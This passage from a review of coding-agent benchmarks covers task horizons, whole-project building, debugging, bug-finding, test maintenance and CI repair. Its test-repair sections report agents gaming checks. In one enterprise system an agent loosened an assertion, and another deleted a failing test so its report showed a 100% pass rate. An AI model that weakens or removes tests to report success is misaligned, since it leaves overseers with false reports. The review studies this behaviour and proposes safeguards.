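METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Including them raises the horizons, while Witkin's objections mostly lower them. No one had tested whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. Testing this requires data that ErnestScribbler has asked METR to release.

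Witkin's other two objections concern the tasks. Of the 35 groups of tasks that Witkin could identify in the main part of the suite, eleven had public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. Models may have memorised some of the answers. Unlike the problem with the human times, this affects only some tasks. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Those models are now very old, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but the gap between tidy and messy work remains.

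*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes that argument with newer data, comparing extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

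Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks; METR did not measure it. He acknowledges the objection that the index may not be the right measure. Another objection is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no agent could reach 80% at any length. These objections could shrink the gap a great deal, but a factor of more than 100 is hard to explain entirely this way. More likely, both numbers are roughly right for different kinds of work, and 80% success on tidy benchmark tasks is weak evidence of 80% success on whatever a company's staff ask for.

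### Whole repositories from a specification

Researchers can also give agents very large tasks directly, rather than inferring a horizon from a curve. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 17 tasks that each ask for a complete software project, such as a framework for command-line programs, a tool for storing large files alongside a project's history, or a filter that estimates position for navigation. The agent starts with an empty folder, a document listing the required behaviour, and another specifying the names and inputs that other programs will use to call the software. It has two hours, cannot download the original project, and must pass every hidden test.

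| Model | Harness | Projects completed (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 |

Astra in Codex took about four and a quarter hours for all 17 projects, an average of 15 minutes each, and cost about $81. It failed two of them, passing 505 of 507 tests on one and 308 of 320 on the other. Across the 18 combinations of model and harness, 121 runs failed with complete test results, and 95 of those passed at least 90% of their tests. Another 51 runs had no complete test result, mostly because they ran out of time or stopped without submitting.

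Each combination had one scored run per task, so luck may explain some of the three-project gap between harnesses. Memorization is probably a bigger concern, because the first 11 tasks come from famous projects that the models have very likely seen in training. The four combinations in the table succeeded in 84% of attempts at those tasks (37 of 44), but only 63% of attempts at the six less familiar ones (15 of 24). Those six may also be harder for other reasons, and 63% would still be impressive for whole projects.

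### Why a short task can be harder than a long one

The best agent completed 88% of the Zero2Repo projects, some of which would presumably take a person days to write. On Real-SWE's ten changes to private company code, the best agent succeeded in 39% of its runs. This comparison is loose because the models differ and there are few tasks, but the benchmarks also differ in ways that should favour agents on the larger Zero2Repo projects.

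In Zero2Repo, nearly everything the agent needs to know is written down. For example, the specification for a project that reads configuration files requires that users can supply their own converter for decimal numbers without affecting whole numbers. An agent can write that feature, test it on 0.1 and 7, and fix it if either result is wrong. The 17 specifications contain 138 such groups of requirements, about eight per project, and the agent can work through many of them one at a time.

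METR would not count a set of independent pieces as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system can be a long task because each fix reveals a problem that can be understood only from the earlier ones. Building a project from a specification falls somewhere between the two, since the parts must fit together but the agent chooses how.

A simple model shows how much checking matters. Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 97% of the time. The numbers are invented:

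| Task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 steps, and the agent can't check its work | 54% |
| 20 steps, and it finds and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes | 94% |
| 3 steps with the same checking, but it must also work out an earlier decision, which it gets right 60% of the time | 59% |

Apart from that one decision, the third task is the shortest, but the agent is far less likely to complete it than the 20-step task with checking. More testing by the agent doesn't help, because its tests rest on the same wrong assumption. The same would happen if the agent missed a tax rule in Real-SWE's billing task.

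Agents may also have to build on their own earlier decisions. SWE-EVO tests agents on changes that span several versions of a project, so they have to extend an existing design without breaking the code that depends on it. SlopCodeBench has agents add to the same code repeatedly and tracks how its quality degrades. A careless first addition can pass all its tests and still leave duplicated rules or tangled functions that make the fifth addition much harder. Benchmarks that discard the code after one submission, such as Zero2Repo, cannot detect this problem.

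## Can agents find and fix bugs?

Agents can usually find a bug when the program is small or the bug report points to the code responsible. They do worse when the symptom appears far from its cause, as often happens in systems spread over several machines, because they tend to settle on the first plausible explanation. When they search a project without being told what bugs it has, they find many real ones, but mostly not the ones maintainers go on to fix.

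### The steps of debugging

Debugging has five steps:

1. Reproduce the failure, by making the program go wrong on demand.
2. Locate the faulty code.
3. Explain why that code causes the failure.
4. Repair it.
5. Check for regressions, which are things that used to work and that the repair has broken.

On the pylint task described earlier, SWE-agent went through the first four steps and skipped the last.

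A mistake in one step usually spoils the later ones. An agent that explains a bug incorrectly will probably repair the wrong code, and one that can't reproduce the failure can't tell whether its repair worked. SWE-bench scores only the finished patch, so a score of zero could result from a mistake in any step. The four studies in this section separate locating, explaining and repairing more than SWE-bench does. None of them scores reproduction or regression checks separately, so the evidence on those two steps is indirect.

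### Locating a fault in a short program

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, tested the second step almost in isolation. They made 610 faulty programs from 144 correct Python solutions to puzzles on the programming site LeetCode, planting a single mistake in one line of each program. For example, a program that finds the best profit from buying and then selling a share should subtract the lowest price so far from today's price, but the faulty copy adds them. Other mistakes included an off-by-one number, a wrong variable, and a swapped "and" and "or". The agent received the puzzle's description and the code, knew that there was exactly one bug, and had to name the faulty line.

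Each agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it could only read the code. In the second, it could also run the program and use a debugger, a tool for pausing a running program, stepping through it and inspecting its values. In the third, it had the same tools and instructions to use them.

The puzzles are public, and the models had very likely seen solutions to them in training. To guard against memorisation, Daxerer and colleagues rewrote each program in up to five ways, for instance by renaming the variables, restructuring the loops or adding code that does nothing. They kept a rewritten program only if the correct version still passed its tests, the faulty version failed at the same point as before, and undoing the planted mistake repaired it. That left 3,022 rewritten programs. The table shows how often each model named the right line or another line of the same statement:

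| Model | Original programs, reading only | Rewritten, reading only | Rewritten, tools optional | Rewritten, tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |

Renaming the variables hardly changed the results, even though it broke up more than half of the short sequences of text in a typical program, so the models weren't relying on exact recall. They could still have recognised a puzzle from its description and compared the code with a solution they remembered. The rewrites that lowered accuracy restructured loops and wrapped conditions in double negations. In about 70% of their new errors on those programs, Luna and Qwen flagged a double negation as a bug, though it is odd-looking but harmless.

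The debugger added little. Encouraging Luna and Qwen to use it removed about 60% of their remaining errors on rewritten programs, but they used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. Sol did not improve, and its cost per 1,000 programs rose from $3.41 to $13.98. When the tools were optional, the agents opened the interactive debugger in at most 6% of runs. Sol and Qwen mostly ran the program on a few inputs they chose, while Luna usually answered after only reading the code.

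These programs are typically 8 to 19 lines long, depending on the puzzle's difficulty, and each comes with a precise description of what it should do. In a real repository, much of the difficulty is finding the relevant code. Daxerer and colleagues warn that the results don't carry over directly to projects with many files, vague requirements or faults that involve several statements.

### When the failure lies between machines

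A distributed system, such as a database that keeps copies of its data on three servers, can fail because two messages arrived in an unusual order or because one machine crashed at the wrong moment. The evidence is often spread across the logs of different machines, and engineers may be unable to reproduce the failure.

The 120 bugs in *DistDebug-Bench* come from 11 such systems, including Kubernetes, Kafka and Elasticsearch. The agent receives the original report, any attached logs, and the code as it stood before the fix. It must name the blocks of code that caused the failure but doesn't repair them. Three people independently identified the faulty blocks for each bug from the historical fix, then settled their differences. The median block is four lines long, and nearly half of the bugs involve more than one block.

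Averaged over three attempts per bug, GPT-6 Astra's answers covered 86.1% of the responsible files but only 72.6% of the responsible blocks. Claude Opus 5.5 was close behind, with 84.5% and 71.8%. Fewer than half of the blocks in each model's answers were responsible for the bug.

The explanations suggest that agents often notice the right code but name something else as the cause. Astra's written explanations mentioned 83.3% of the responsible functions, but its formal answers included only 59.8%. In a review of 20 GPT-5.4 answers that had scored zero, nine rested on a wrong hypothesis and seven were incomplete. The other four explained the failure correctly but pointed to a different place where a fix might also have worked, so the scores are slightly too harsh.

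To see whether agents revise a wrong hypothesis, the researchers checked 124 recorded runs for final answers outside the first two source files the agent opened. Only 9 of the 26 such runs succeeded, compared with 71 of the 98 runs whose final answer included at least one of those files. Agents therefore seem to depend heavily on starting in the right place, though harder bugs also lead to longer searches, which would produce the same pattern. Most of the runs used the OpenCode harness, which the researchers had paired only with older models, so current models may recover more often.

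The agents also had few ways to test their hypotheses. They had instructions to avoid long tests and networked services, so they mostly had to judge an explanation by reading. Even when they could run something, some gave up because they tried to recreate the entire incident instead of checking one suspect part.

A small pilot looked at how diagnosis affects repair. The researchers chose six bugs for which they had both a good and a poor diagnosis from the same model and harness. A repair agent then attempted each bug three times under each of three conditions, for 18 attempts per condition:

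| Diagnosis given to the repair agent | Patches that changed the responsible code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 18 | $2.02 |
| Poor | 0 of 18 | $1.54 |
| Good | 9 of 18 | $1.34 |

A good diagnosis clearly helped, but six bugs are too few to say by how much. The pilot recorded only whether a patch changed the responsible code, not whether the patch worked. Even when the diagnosis named all of that code, half of the patches did not change it.

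### One ZooKeeper bug, two attempts

ZooKeeper is a service that keeps shared data consistent across a group of servers. One server leads, and the group can work as long as a majority of its servers, called a quorum, is available. To shorten the interruption when the group elects a new leader, ZooKeeper's developers had made each server keep its in-memory copy of the data when it shut down its service for an election. Bug ZooKeeper-2845 was a side effect of that change:

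1. Server C, the leader, records a new change in its log on disk.
2. Servers A and B restart before they receive the change, and form a quorum without C.
3. C rejoins. Its retained in-memory copy doesn't contain the change, so C appears to match the others and the change stays in its log.
4. C restarts later and replays its log. It now holds data that A and B lack.

The fault is in the function `ZooKeeperServer.shutdown`, which kept the old copy. But the bug report is mostly about leader elections, quorums and synchronisation, and the code for those is in the `quorum` subfolder, which doesn't contain that function.

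In one attempt, GPT-5.3-Codex searched for the word "retain", the database class's name, and the classes that synchronise servers. It read the code for loading and synchronising data and concluded that synchronisation was at fault. This explanation is coherent, because synchronisation does fail to correct C. In another attempt, the same model began with similar searches but also looked for "clear" and "shutdown", which led it to the shutdown function and the right answer.

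The first attempt went wrong because the agent stopped where the failure becomes visible, without investigating why C's memory and log differed. A patch based on its diagnosis might add a check to the synchronisation code, which could hide this symptom while servers still kept stale data. More searching within the `quorum` folder wouldn't have helped, because the cause was outside it.

### What better evidence changes

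*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents improve when given better evidence. Unlike DistDebug-Bench, it requires a working repair, which a hidden test checks. Its main results cover the 31 hardest of its 60 bugs, those that require reasoning about the timing of events or the rules machines use to coordinate. Ten models attempted each bug once from a description of the symptom and once with extra debugging context.

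The extra context was typically about 300 tokens long. It could be a log, the output of a failing test, a record of what each part of the program was doing when it froze, or notes on suspicious code. Claude Opus 4.6 prepared it and was not allowed to include the fix or point directly to it.

The average pass rate rose from 31.0% to 50.0%, and all ten models improved. Among the 310 pairs of runs, 72 changed from failure to success and 13 from success to failure, which is too lopsided to be luck. GPT-5.4 rose from 41.9% to 67.7%, and GLM 4.7 from 9.7% to 48.4%. Opus 4.6 gained less, from 51.6% to 64.5%, but used 61% fewer tokens. These are all older models, and newer ones would probably need less help.

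The gain varied with the kind of bug:

| Kind of bug | Bugs | Symptom only | With extra context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing conflicts, such as two tasks each waiting for the other | 4 | 30.0% | 75.0% |
| Copies of data that disagree | 9 | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| Lost or stuck resources and messages | 5 | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Errors in coordination and recovery | 13 | 27.7% | 39.2% |

The first row covers only four bugs, so the 45-point gain is a rough figure. The gain makes sense, though, because a record of a frozen program shows directly which task is stuck, whereas finding it from the code means considering a huge number of possible orderings.

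Sometimes the context supplies a fact that a model can't get by reading the code. In ZooKeeper-4846, a server that recovers from a crash can attach the wrong access permissions to its data. Nine of the ten models failed to fix this bug from the symptom alone. All ten fixed it when they received the table of permissions as it stood after the recovery.

Accurate evidence can also mislead an agent. A bug in the database Kvrocks makes the main server stall while sending data to a slow copy, and the server's log of recent changes grows until it fills the disk. As extra context, Opus 4.6 received the output of a failing test, which reported that disk use had passed 512 MB. By coincidence, Kvrocks also limits the size of that log to 512 MB by default, and the model fixated on the match. It read the faulty code at step 15 and worked out the real mechanism at step 128, but by step 158 it had concluded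 that the settings were to blame, and its final patch changed only default settings. Without the extra context, the same model had patched the right code in 49 steps.

The 19-point gain probably overstates what an agent could achieve by gathering its own evidence. Some of the context came from running a test that already reproduced the failure, and reproducing a failure is often the hardest part of the job. Some of the code notes also come close to a diagnosis. One describes a recovery function that assigns the same index number to every record it restores. The pass rates also don't show that the repairs were safe, because the hidden test mainly checks that the original failure is gone. The Kvrocks patches that passed stayed only about 6% under the 512 MB limit and lacked a safeguard that the project's own fix added.

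### Looking for bugs without a report

In SWE-bench and the bug-fixing tasks in Senior SWE-Bench, agents start with a known problem. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find bugs themselves. Two of the four researchers work at the company LogicStar.ai. The team took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and used AI models to help identify 2,457 bugs that were already present and that maintainers fixed in the next 18 months. Agents then audited the January code, and another model compared their findings with the maintainers' fixes. A manual check of 100 of the 2,457 bugs rejected 12.

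Asked to audit a whole project in one go, agents found under 1% of the listed bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and ran a separate session on each, which raised the share roughly tenfold:

| Model and reasoning effort | Findings | Share of maintainer-fixed bugs found | Share of findings that match a maintainer's fix | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
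| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, high | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | $164 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | $421 |

The models that found more of the maintainers' bugs did so mainly by reporting more findings. Most of the other findings were also real. A panel of AI judges, told to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, confirmed 85% of a sample of findings, ranging from 64% to 95% depending on the model. One of the researchers graded some of the same findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel 93% of the time. The panel's confirmations also suggest that agents can often reproduce a bug in these projects once they have a description of it.

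Agents and maintainers concentrate on different kinds of bugs. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons, similar to the mistakes Daxerer and colleagues planted, made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing support for a kind of input the program should accept made up 7.7% of the agents' findings and 18.0% of the fixes. Maintainers also fixed more bugs that show up only in a particular environment, or only when someone looks at the output. An agent that mostly reads code is unlikely to notice, for example, that a chart looks wrong.

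Repeated runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped with one another about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes, even within a single type of bug. Other models found 87% of the listed bugs that Luna found in all nine runs, but only 5% of those that Luna never found. Running several models therefore adds less variety than one might hope.

### Is it a failure to find different bugs?

Agents fail as a replacement for bug reports from users. The best agent missed about four fifths of the bugs that maintainers considered worth fixing. It also produced about 400 findings per project, and at five minutes each, one person would need nearly 700 hours to read all 8,285. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would still be unfixed after a decade.

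But maintainers may leave an important bug unfixed because they lack the time or don't know about it. Paina and colleagues argue that if time were the only constraint, the unfixed bugs would be of the same types as the fixed ones, and they aren't. This is a good argument against lack of time as the explanation, but maintainers may still not know about the bugs. They learn about many bugs from users, who are more likely to report a crash or a missing feature than a slightly wrong calculation. Agents may be finding errors that nobody notices, some of which could matter a great deal in a program that handles money or measurements.

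The findings are therefore probably useful as a supplement, especially if agents can also fix the bugs cheaply. Knowing how useful they are would require asking maintainers which bugs they want fixed, because the judges in PROBE decided only whether a bug was real. The precision figures also understate the agents' performance, because the list covers only 18 months of fixes. Even if a search found exactly the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years, only 26 to 47% of its findings would match the list, though that is still at least three times the best agent's 8.1%.

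### Which bugs agents are likely to solve

The best predictor of success is how close the available evidence is to the fault. On DistDebug-Bench reports without a stack trace (a list of the functions that were running when the program failed), GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the responsible blocks when the report named a responsible function and 65.6% when it named none of the responsible code. A stack trace from the wrong part of the system may be worse than none. On reports that named none of the responsible code, GPT-5.2-Codex found 44.9% of the blocks without a stack trace and 14.3% with one that pointed to another component. Only seven bugs were in the second group, but the result fits what happened with Kvrocks.

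It also matters how much of the system an engineer has to consider at once. Yan and colleagues sorted their 60 bugs by this measure:

| What the diagnosis requires | Bugs | Symptom only | With extra context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process and the input that triggers the failure | 14 | 67.9% | 77.1% |
| The state of several processes | 15 | 48.0% | 62.7% |
| Coordination rules and timing across processes | 31 | 31.0% | 50.0% |

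On the 31 hardest bugs, differences between bugs accounted for about five times as much of the variation in results as differences between the ten models, even though the models' pass rates ranged from 6.5% to 51.6%. A team deciding what to delegate should therefore consider the bug before the model rankings.

By contrast, agents did about equally well on old and recent bugs in both distributed-systems benchmarks, even though the older fixes have been public for longer. DDBench also found no link between agents' success and a project's popularity, and DistDebug-Bench found no link between success and the amount of public discussion about a bug. These results make it less likely that memorised fixes explain much of the agents' success on these bugs.

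## Can agents repair and maintain tests?

Agents can usually repair a test broken by an intentional code change, especially if they get both the error output and that change. They are worse at noticing tests that still pass but no longer check the right thing, and at fixing failures caused by the environment. A passing suite is weaker evidence of a real repair when the agent can edit the tests, because deleting or loosening a check can also make the suite pass.

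### Why tests fail

Engineers call a failing test red and a passing one green. A test that used to be green can turn red for four reasons, and each needs a different repair:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The test is out of date | Someone changed the program's behaviour on purpose | Update the test |
| The code is wrong | A change broke something that should still work | Fix the code and leave the test alone |
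| The environment changed | A library released a new version, or a package is missing | Fix the setup |
| The test fails at random | The test waits two seconds for a reply that sometimes takes three | Remove the dependence on luck |

A single run can't show whether a failure is flaky, meaning random. *TestSuiteBench*, a 2026 benchmark of how well agents write test suites, attributes a failure to timing if the test relies on a fixed wait and other tests in the same file have both passed and failed on repeated trials. It makes an exception if the failure recurs on every replay.

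### One red test, two opposite repairs

Suppose a shop charges $5 for shipping, but ships orders of $50 or more for free. A test checks that `shipping_fee(50)` returns 0. After a new commit the test turns red, and the log shows that it expected 0 and got 5. Here are two possible histories:

- The shop raised the threshold for free shipping to $75. The code is right, so the agent should change the test to expect 5 for a $50 order, and add a check that a $75 order ships free.
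- A developer tidied the function and typed `total > 50` instead of `total >= 50`. The test is right, so the agent should restore the `>=` and leave the test alone.

The log is identical in both cases. Changing the code back in the first case would undo a business decision, and updating the test in the second would make it expect the bug, but the suite would pass after either mistake. The agent can tell the cases apart only by finding out what the shop intended, perhaps from the commit message or the issue. *SpecGuard* (2026), a system for finding benchmark tasks whose tests contradict the request, similarly tells its AI judge that a failing test doesn't by itself prove a conflict and that it must compare the test with the behaviour the issue describes.

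Accepting either 0 or 5 would make the test pass in both cases, but it would be a false repair. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a scenario with the same structure. A test file requires two different answers for the input 900, so it always fails. A senior engineer loosens one check from "900 gives 576" to "900 gives 576 or 784", with a commit message about fixing worked answers. An agent that runs the tests and reports a pass without reading that commit vouches for a check that accepts a wrong answer.

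### Repairing tests after a deliberate change

*Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that attributed about a fifth of failures in software systems to broken tests. It uses 500 real cases from 15 popular Java projects, all from commits made between May 2024 and April 2026. In each case, the original test passed on the old code and failed on the new code, and the developers' updated test passed on the new code. Because the right answer was always to change the test, the study measures how well models update tests but not how well they decide whether the test or the code is at fault.

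Even so, finding the cause can be hard. In one case from the database Druid, a commit changed 18 methods and broke a test. The test called two of those methods directly, but neither was the cause. The test broke because a helper class further down the chain of calls had begun to store an original record instead of a copy.

Chen and colleagues varied what three models received with the broken test. The table shows the share of repaired tests that ran and passed:

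| Context given to the model | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure log | 17.6% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| Code changes, file by file | 52.4% | 55.6% | 59.2% |
| Both | 60.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| Both, plus five related pieces of unchanged code | 62.2% | 60.2% | 69.0% |

The code changes matter most, which makes sense because the log shows only where the test broke. More context didn't always help. Qwen3-Coder did slightly better with three related pieces of code than with five. Showing the models similar tests from the old version didn't help either, and DeepSeek's pass rate fell from 60.8% to around 25%, probably because those tests contained the same outdated code as the broken test.

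All three models did better when they could see the error from their own failed repair and try again, with most of the gain coming in the first round. This worked better than a fresh attempt without the error. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, 72.0%, using a sequence of prompts for diagnosing the failure, analysing the change, planning and then editing.

These were single models answering prompts. Chen and colleagues also tested an agent, Codex running GPT-5.4, on 27 cases that GPT-5.4 had failed on its own. All 27 came from commits that changed at least 100 Java files. Codex repaired 12 of them (44%), and 20 (74%) when it also received the log, the relevant changes and the related code. GPT-5.4 had failed 155 of the 500 cases with the fullest context. If Codex repaired the same shares of those 155 and kept all the model's successes, it would repair about 83% of the 500 without the extra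 context and 92% with it. These are rough estimates from 27 cases, though those cases are probably harder than most of the 155. GPT-5.4 is also an older model now.

In one of the 27, a change to the database IoTDB meant that the test's setup code no longer matched the program. Without the extra context, Codex mistakenly rewrote the test's checks as if the program's results had changed. With the context, it repaired the setup and left the checks as they were.

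A retry loop stops when the test passes, so a model that is editing the test can end the loop by weakening it. Chen and colleagues therefore had an AI judge compare repairs with the developers' versions and look for weakened checks. A person also inspected a random sample of 383 repairs and agreed with the judge about 98% of the time. Only about 2% of the sampled repairs weakened the test. The judge looked for obvious weakening, such as a missing check, so it could have missed subtler weakening.

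### Tests that pass but should change

A test can also go out of date without turning red. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, gave agents 314 commits from ten Java projects, with the code updated but the tests left as they were. The agents had to work out which tests needed changes and where the project needed new ones. The study covered Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenCode with five models, all of them now old. These are averages over the seven combinations:

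| Tests that the developers changed or added | Share the agents found | Share of the agents' edits that matched the developers' |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking: the test fails on the new code | 68% | 53% |
| Missing: no test covers the new behaviour | 45% | 64% |
| Stale: the test passes but needs an update | 42% | 31% |

The seven combinations of model and harness scored almost the same overall. Agents mostly ran the suite, fixed whatever failed, and stopped when everything passed. One commit to the HTML library jsoup changed how it indents its output. The agents that Shang and colleagues examined closely all fixed the three failing tests but left alone a test called `unwrap`, which strips out line breaks before comparing and so couldn't detect the change.

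The developers rewrote `unwrap` to compare the formatted text, but an agent could reasonably conclude that a test of unwrapping needn't check indentation. Agents are scored against the developers' changes, so the scores understate how many of the agents' choices were sensible. The scores are better evidence that agents follow error messages than of the exact share of stale tests they miss.

Agents may also be adding tests that are more likely to go stale. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits touched test files, compared with 13% of other commits. But 36% of the agents' test commits added mocks, which are stand-ins for real components, compared with 26% of other test commits. A test that uses a mock can keep passing after the real component changes.

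### Why passing isn't enough: TAM-Eval

Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues (2026), in *TAM-Eval*, scored models on 1,539 tasks in Python, Java and Go. Some tasks required new tests, some the repair of faulty ones, and some an update to match newer code. In about half of the repair tasks, the starting tests ran but were missing checks or added little. A model could leave such a test almost as it was and still get a pass, so Bruches and colleagues also measured two other things:

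- Line coverage is the share of the code's lines that the tests execute.
- Mutation coverage is the share of planted faults that the tests detect. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small error, and counts the copies on which at least one test fails.

The shipping function shows why coverage alone is also too weak. Suppose the tool plants two faults, one changing `>=` to `>` and the other changing it to `<`:

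| Test | Passes on the correct code | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Calls `shipping_fee(60)` and checks nothing | Yes | 0 of 2 |
| Checks that `shipping_fee(60)` is 0 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Checks that `shipping_fee(50)` is 0 | Yes | 2 of 2 |

All three tests execute the same lines, but only the last one would catch the developer's typing error.

GPT-5 did best, with a pass rate of 42.4% within three attempts. Its tests raised line coverage by 20.8 points on average but mutation coverage by only 11.7. In Python, line coverage rose by 9.2 points and mutation coverage by just 0.5, so its tests ran more of the code but detected barely more of the planted faults. In Go, line coverage rose by 38.8 points and mutation coverage by 28.1. Updates were difficult for every model.

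These results come from older models that saw only one code file and its test file, with error messages after a failure. Current agents can read the whole project and do better, but they can still write weak checks. In a test-writing task that Raghavendra and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, the model's checks still passed after the researchers replaced the whole function with `return 0`.

### Repairing the whole pipeline

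Besides running tests, a continuous integration pipeline may install packages, build the project, check formatting and run linters, programs that flag suspicious or untidy code. *CI-Repair-Bench* (Muna, Rafi and Chen, 2026) collected 567 real pipeline failures from 103 Python projects and re-ran the entire pipeline on each proposed repair. A repair counted as successful only if every stage passed.

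The best of four models, GPT-5-mini, repaired 18.9%. Its success depended heavily on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Occurrences | Repaired by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 121 | 35.5% |
| Linting | 208 | 17.8% |
| Failed tests | 115 | 13.0% |
| Errors while the program runs | 85 | 10.6% |
| Dependencies | 148 | 6.8% |
| Environment | 32 | 3.1% |
| Configuration | 34 | 2.9% |
| Package installation | 48 | 0% |

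A formatter reports the file and line at fault and can often fix the problem itself, while a log showing two incompatible library versions doesn't indicate which one to change. Pipelines also tend to stop at the first failing step, so a correct repair may only reveal the next failure.

The scoring also makes some categories look harder than they are. Many cases contain several kinds of failure, and a model that fixed a dependency but left a formatting error got credit for neither. The system made only one pass through a fixed sequence (read the log, find the fault, write a patch), so it couldn't learn from the pipeline's response as an agent might.

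Newer results are better but still low. Muna, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *RETRACE*, ran the simple agent mini-SWE-agent on 565 of these failures in October. It repaired 19.6% with MiniMax-M2.5 and 23.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With records of how developers had fixed similar failures, those rates rose to 31.9% and 32.8%, and Codex's rate on a subset rose from 15.5% to 27.5%. The tasks are large. The reference repairs change about 240 lines in ten files on average, and 84% of the tasks involve more than one kind of failure. The two models with full results are not among the strongest available, so the best current agents would probably score higher.

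Stronger models do well once something identifies the problem. In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents had to repair code that broke a project's rules. Claude Fable succeeded in 45% of runs on its own and in 93% when given findings from an outside checker. When the rule was visible in the code, the models almost always succeeded without help. This fits the pattern in the pipeline results, although these were rule violations, not environment failures.

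Environment problems can be hard even to recognise. *DeployBench* (2026) had agents set up research software, and in 55% of the 181 failed runs the setup passed a general check but didn't produce the required results.

### An enterprise system that repaired its own tests

*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that worked on interface tests, which operate a program through its screens as a user would. The agents chose what to test in a prototype of a large business application, wrote and ran the tests, and tried to fix the failures. Lee analysed 300 consecutive reports from 126 days, covering ten groups of test scenarios.

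In seven of the ten groups, the system reached a state where all the remaining tests passed. Two of those successes were false:

- In one group, the agent replaced a check that a value equals 5 with a check that accepts any value other than zero or an empty one.
- In another, the agent failed repeatedly to fix a test and then deleted it. The final report showed a 100% pass rate.

Without those two, the success rate falls from 70% to 50%. Of the three groups that never succeeded, one produced 113 consecutive reports without a runnable test, and the other two had no recorded repair attempts. Page-loading and similar timeouts appeared in 40% of all reports, and rewriting a test can't fix a page that doesn't load.

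The percentages deserve little weight. Ten groups is a small sample, Lee classified the results alone and doesn't name the model, and the data are private, so outsiders see only anonymised totals. The abstract gives an average of 4.4 repair rounds per success, but the results for each group average 3.4. The two false repairs are more useful than the percentages because they show that an agent can produce a clean report by removing the evidence of a problem.

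### Guarding against false repairs

Other evidence suggests that such weakening isn't routine. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps of work by four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. The agents removed 101 lines of checks from existing tests but never marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version passed its own suite while failing the project's original tests. However, the task asked for new tests, which gives an agent less reason to loosen old ones than a failing suite does.

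Lee recommends limiting retries and requiring a person to approve any change to what a test checks and any drop in the number of tests. A project can enforce part of this automatically by running the original tests against the agent's code and flagging any that fail. In the shipping example, this would catch an agent that left the `>` in place and loosened the test. But it would also flag the agent that correctly updated the test for the $75 threshold, so someone who knows the shop's pricing still has to review both changes.

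## Can agents get frontend work and styling right?

Agents get most parts of a frontend right, but they finish a whole application correctly only about half the time, and appearance is usually the weakest part. In *JoyFrontBench*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models build 70 applications. The models averaged 87.7% on the individual tasks, but only 51.5% of the applications met all their essential requirements. Agents are also much better at fixing a precisely described visual defect than at spotting one on the screen.

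### What styling involves, and why tests miss it

The frontend is the part of a program that people see and operate. Styling covers its layout, spacing, colours and responsiveness, which is how it adapts to a phone or a wide monitor. Many projects have their own design conventions, such as a fixed set of colours and button sizes. Engineers write most web styling in CSS, a language whose rules set the size, colour and position of page elements. One rule can affect dozens of pages, so a change that improves one page may spoil another.

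If a payment page has a "Pay" button with white text on a pale grey background, a test that clicks the button and checks that the payment goes through will pass, even though customers can barely read the label. An engineer could add a test for contrast, but to catch other visual defects they would have to foresee every other way the page could look wrong. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven common frontend defects, based on more than 200 submissions to V0, an AI tool for building web pages, and related bug reports. Seven concern appearance: covered elements, crowding, overlapping text, misalignment, poor contrast, overflow and distorted proportions.

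### Ways of grading visual work

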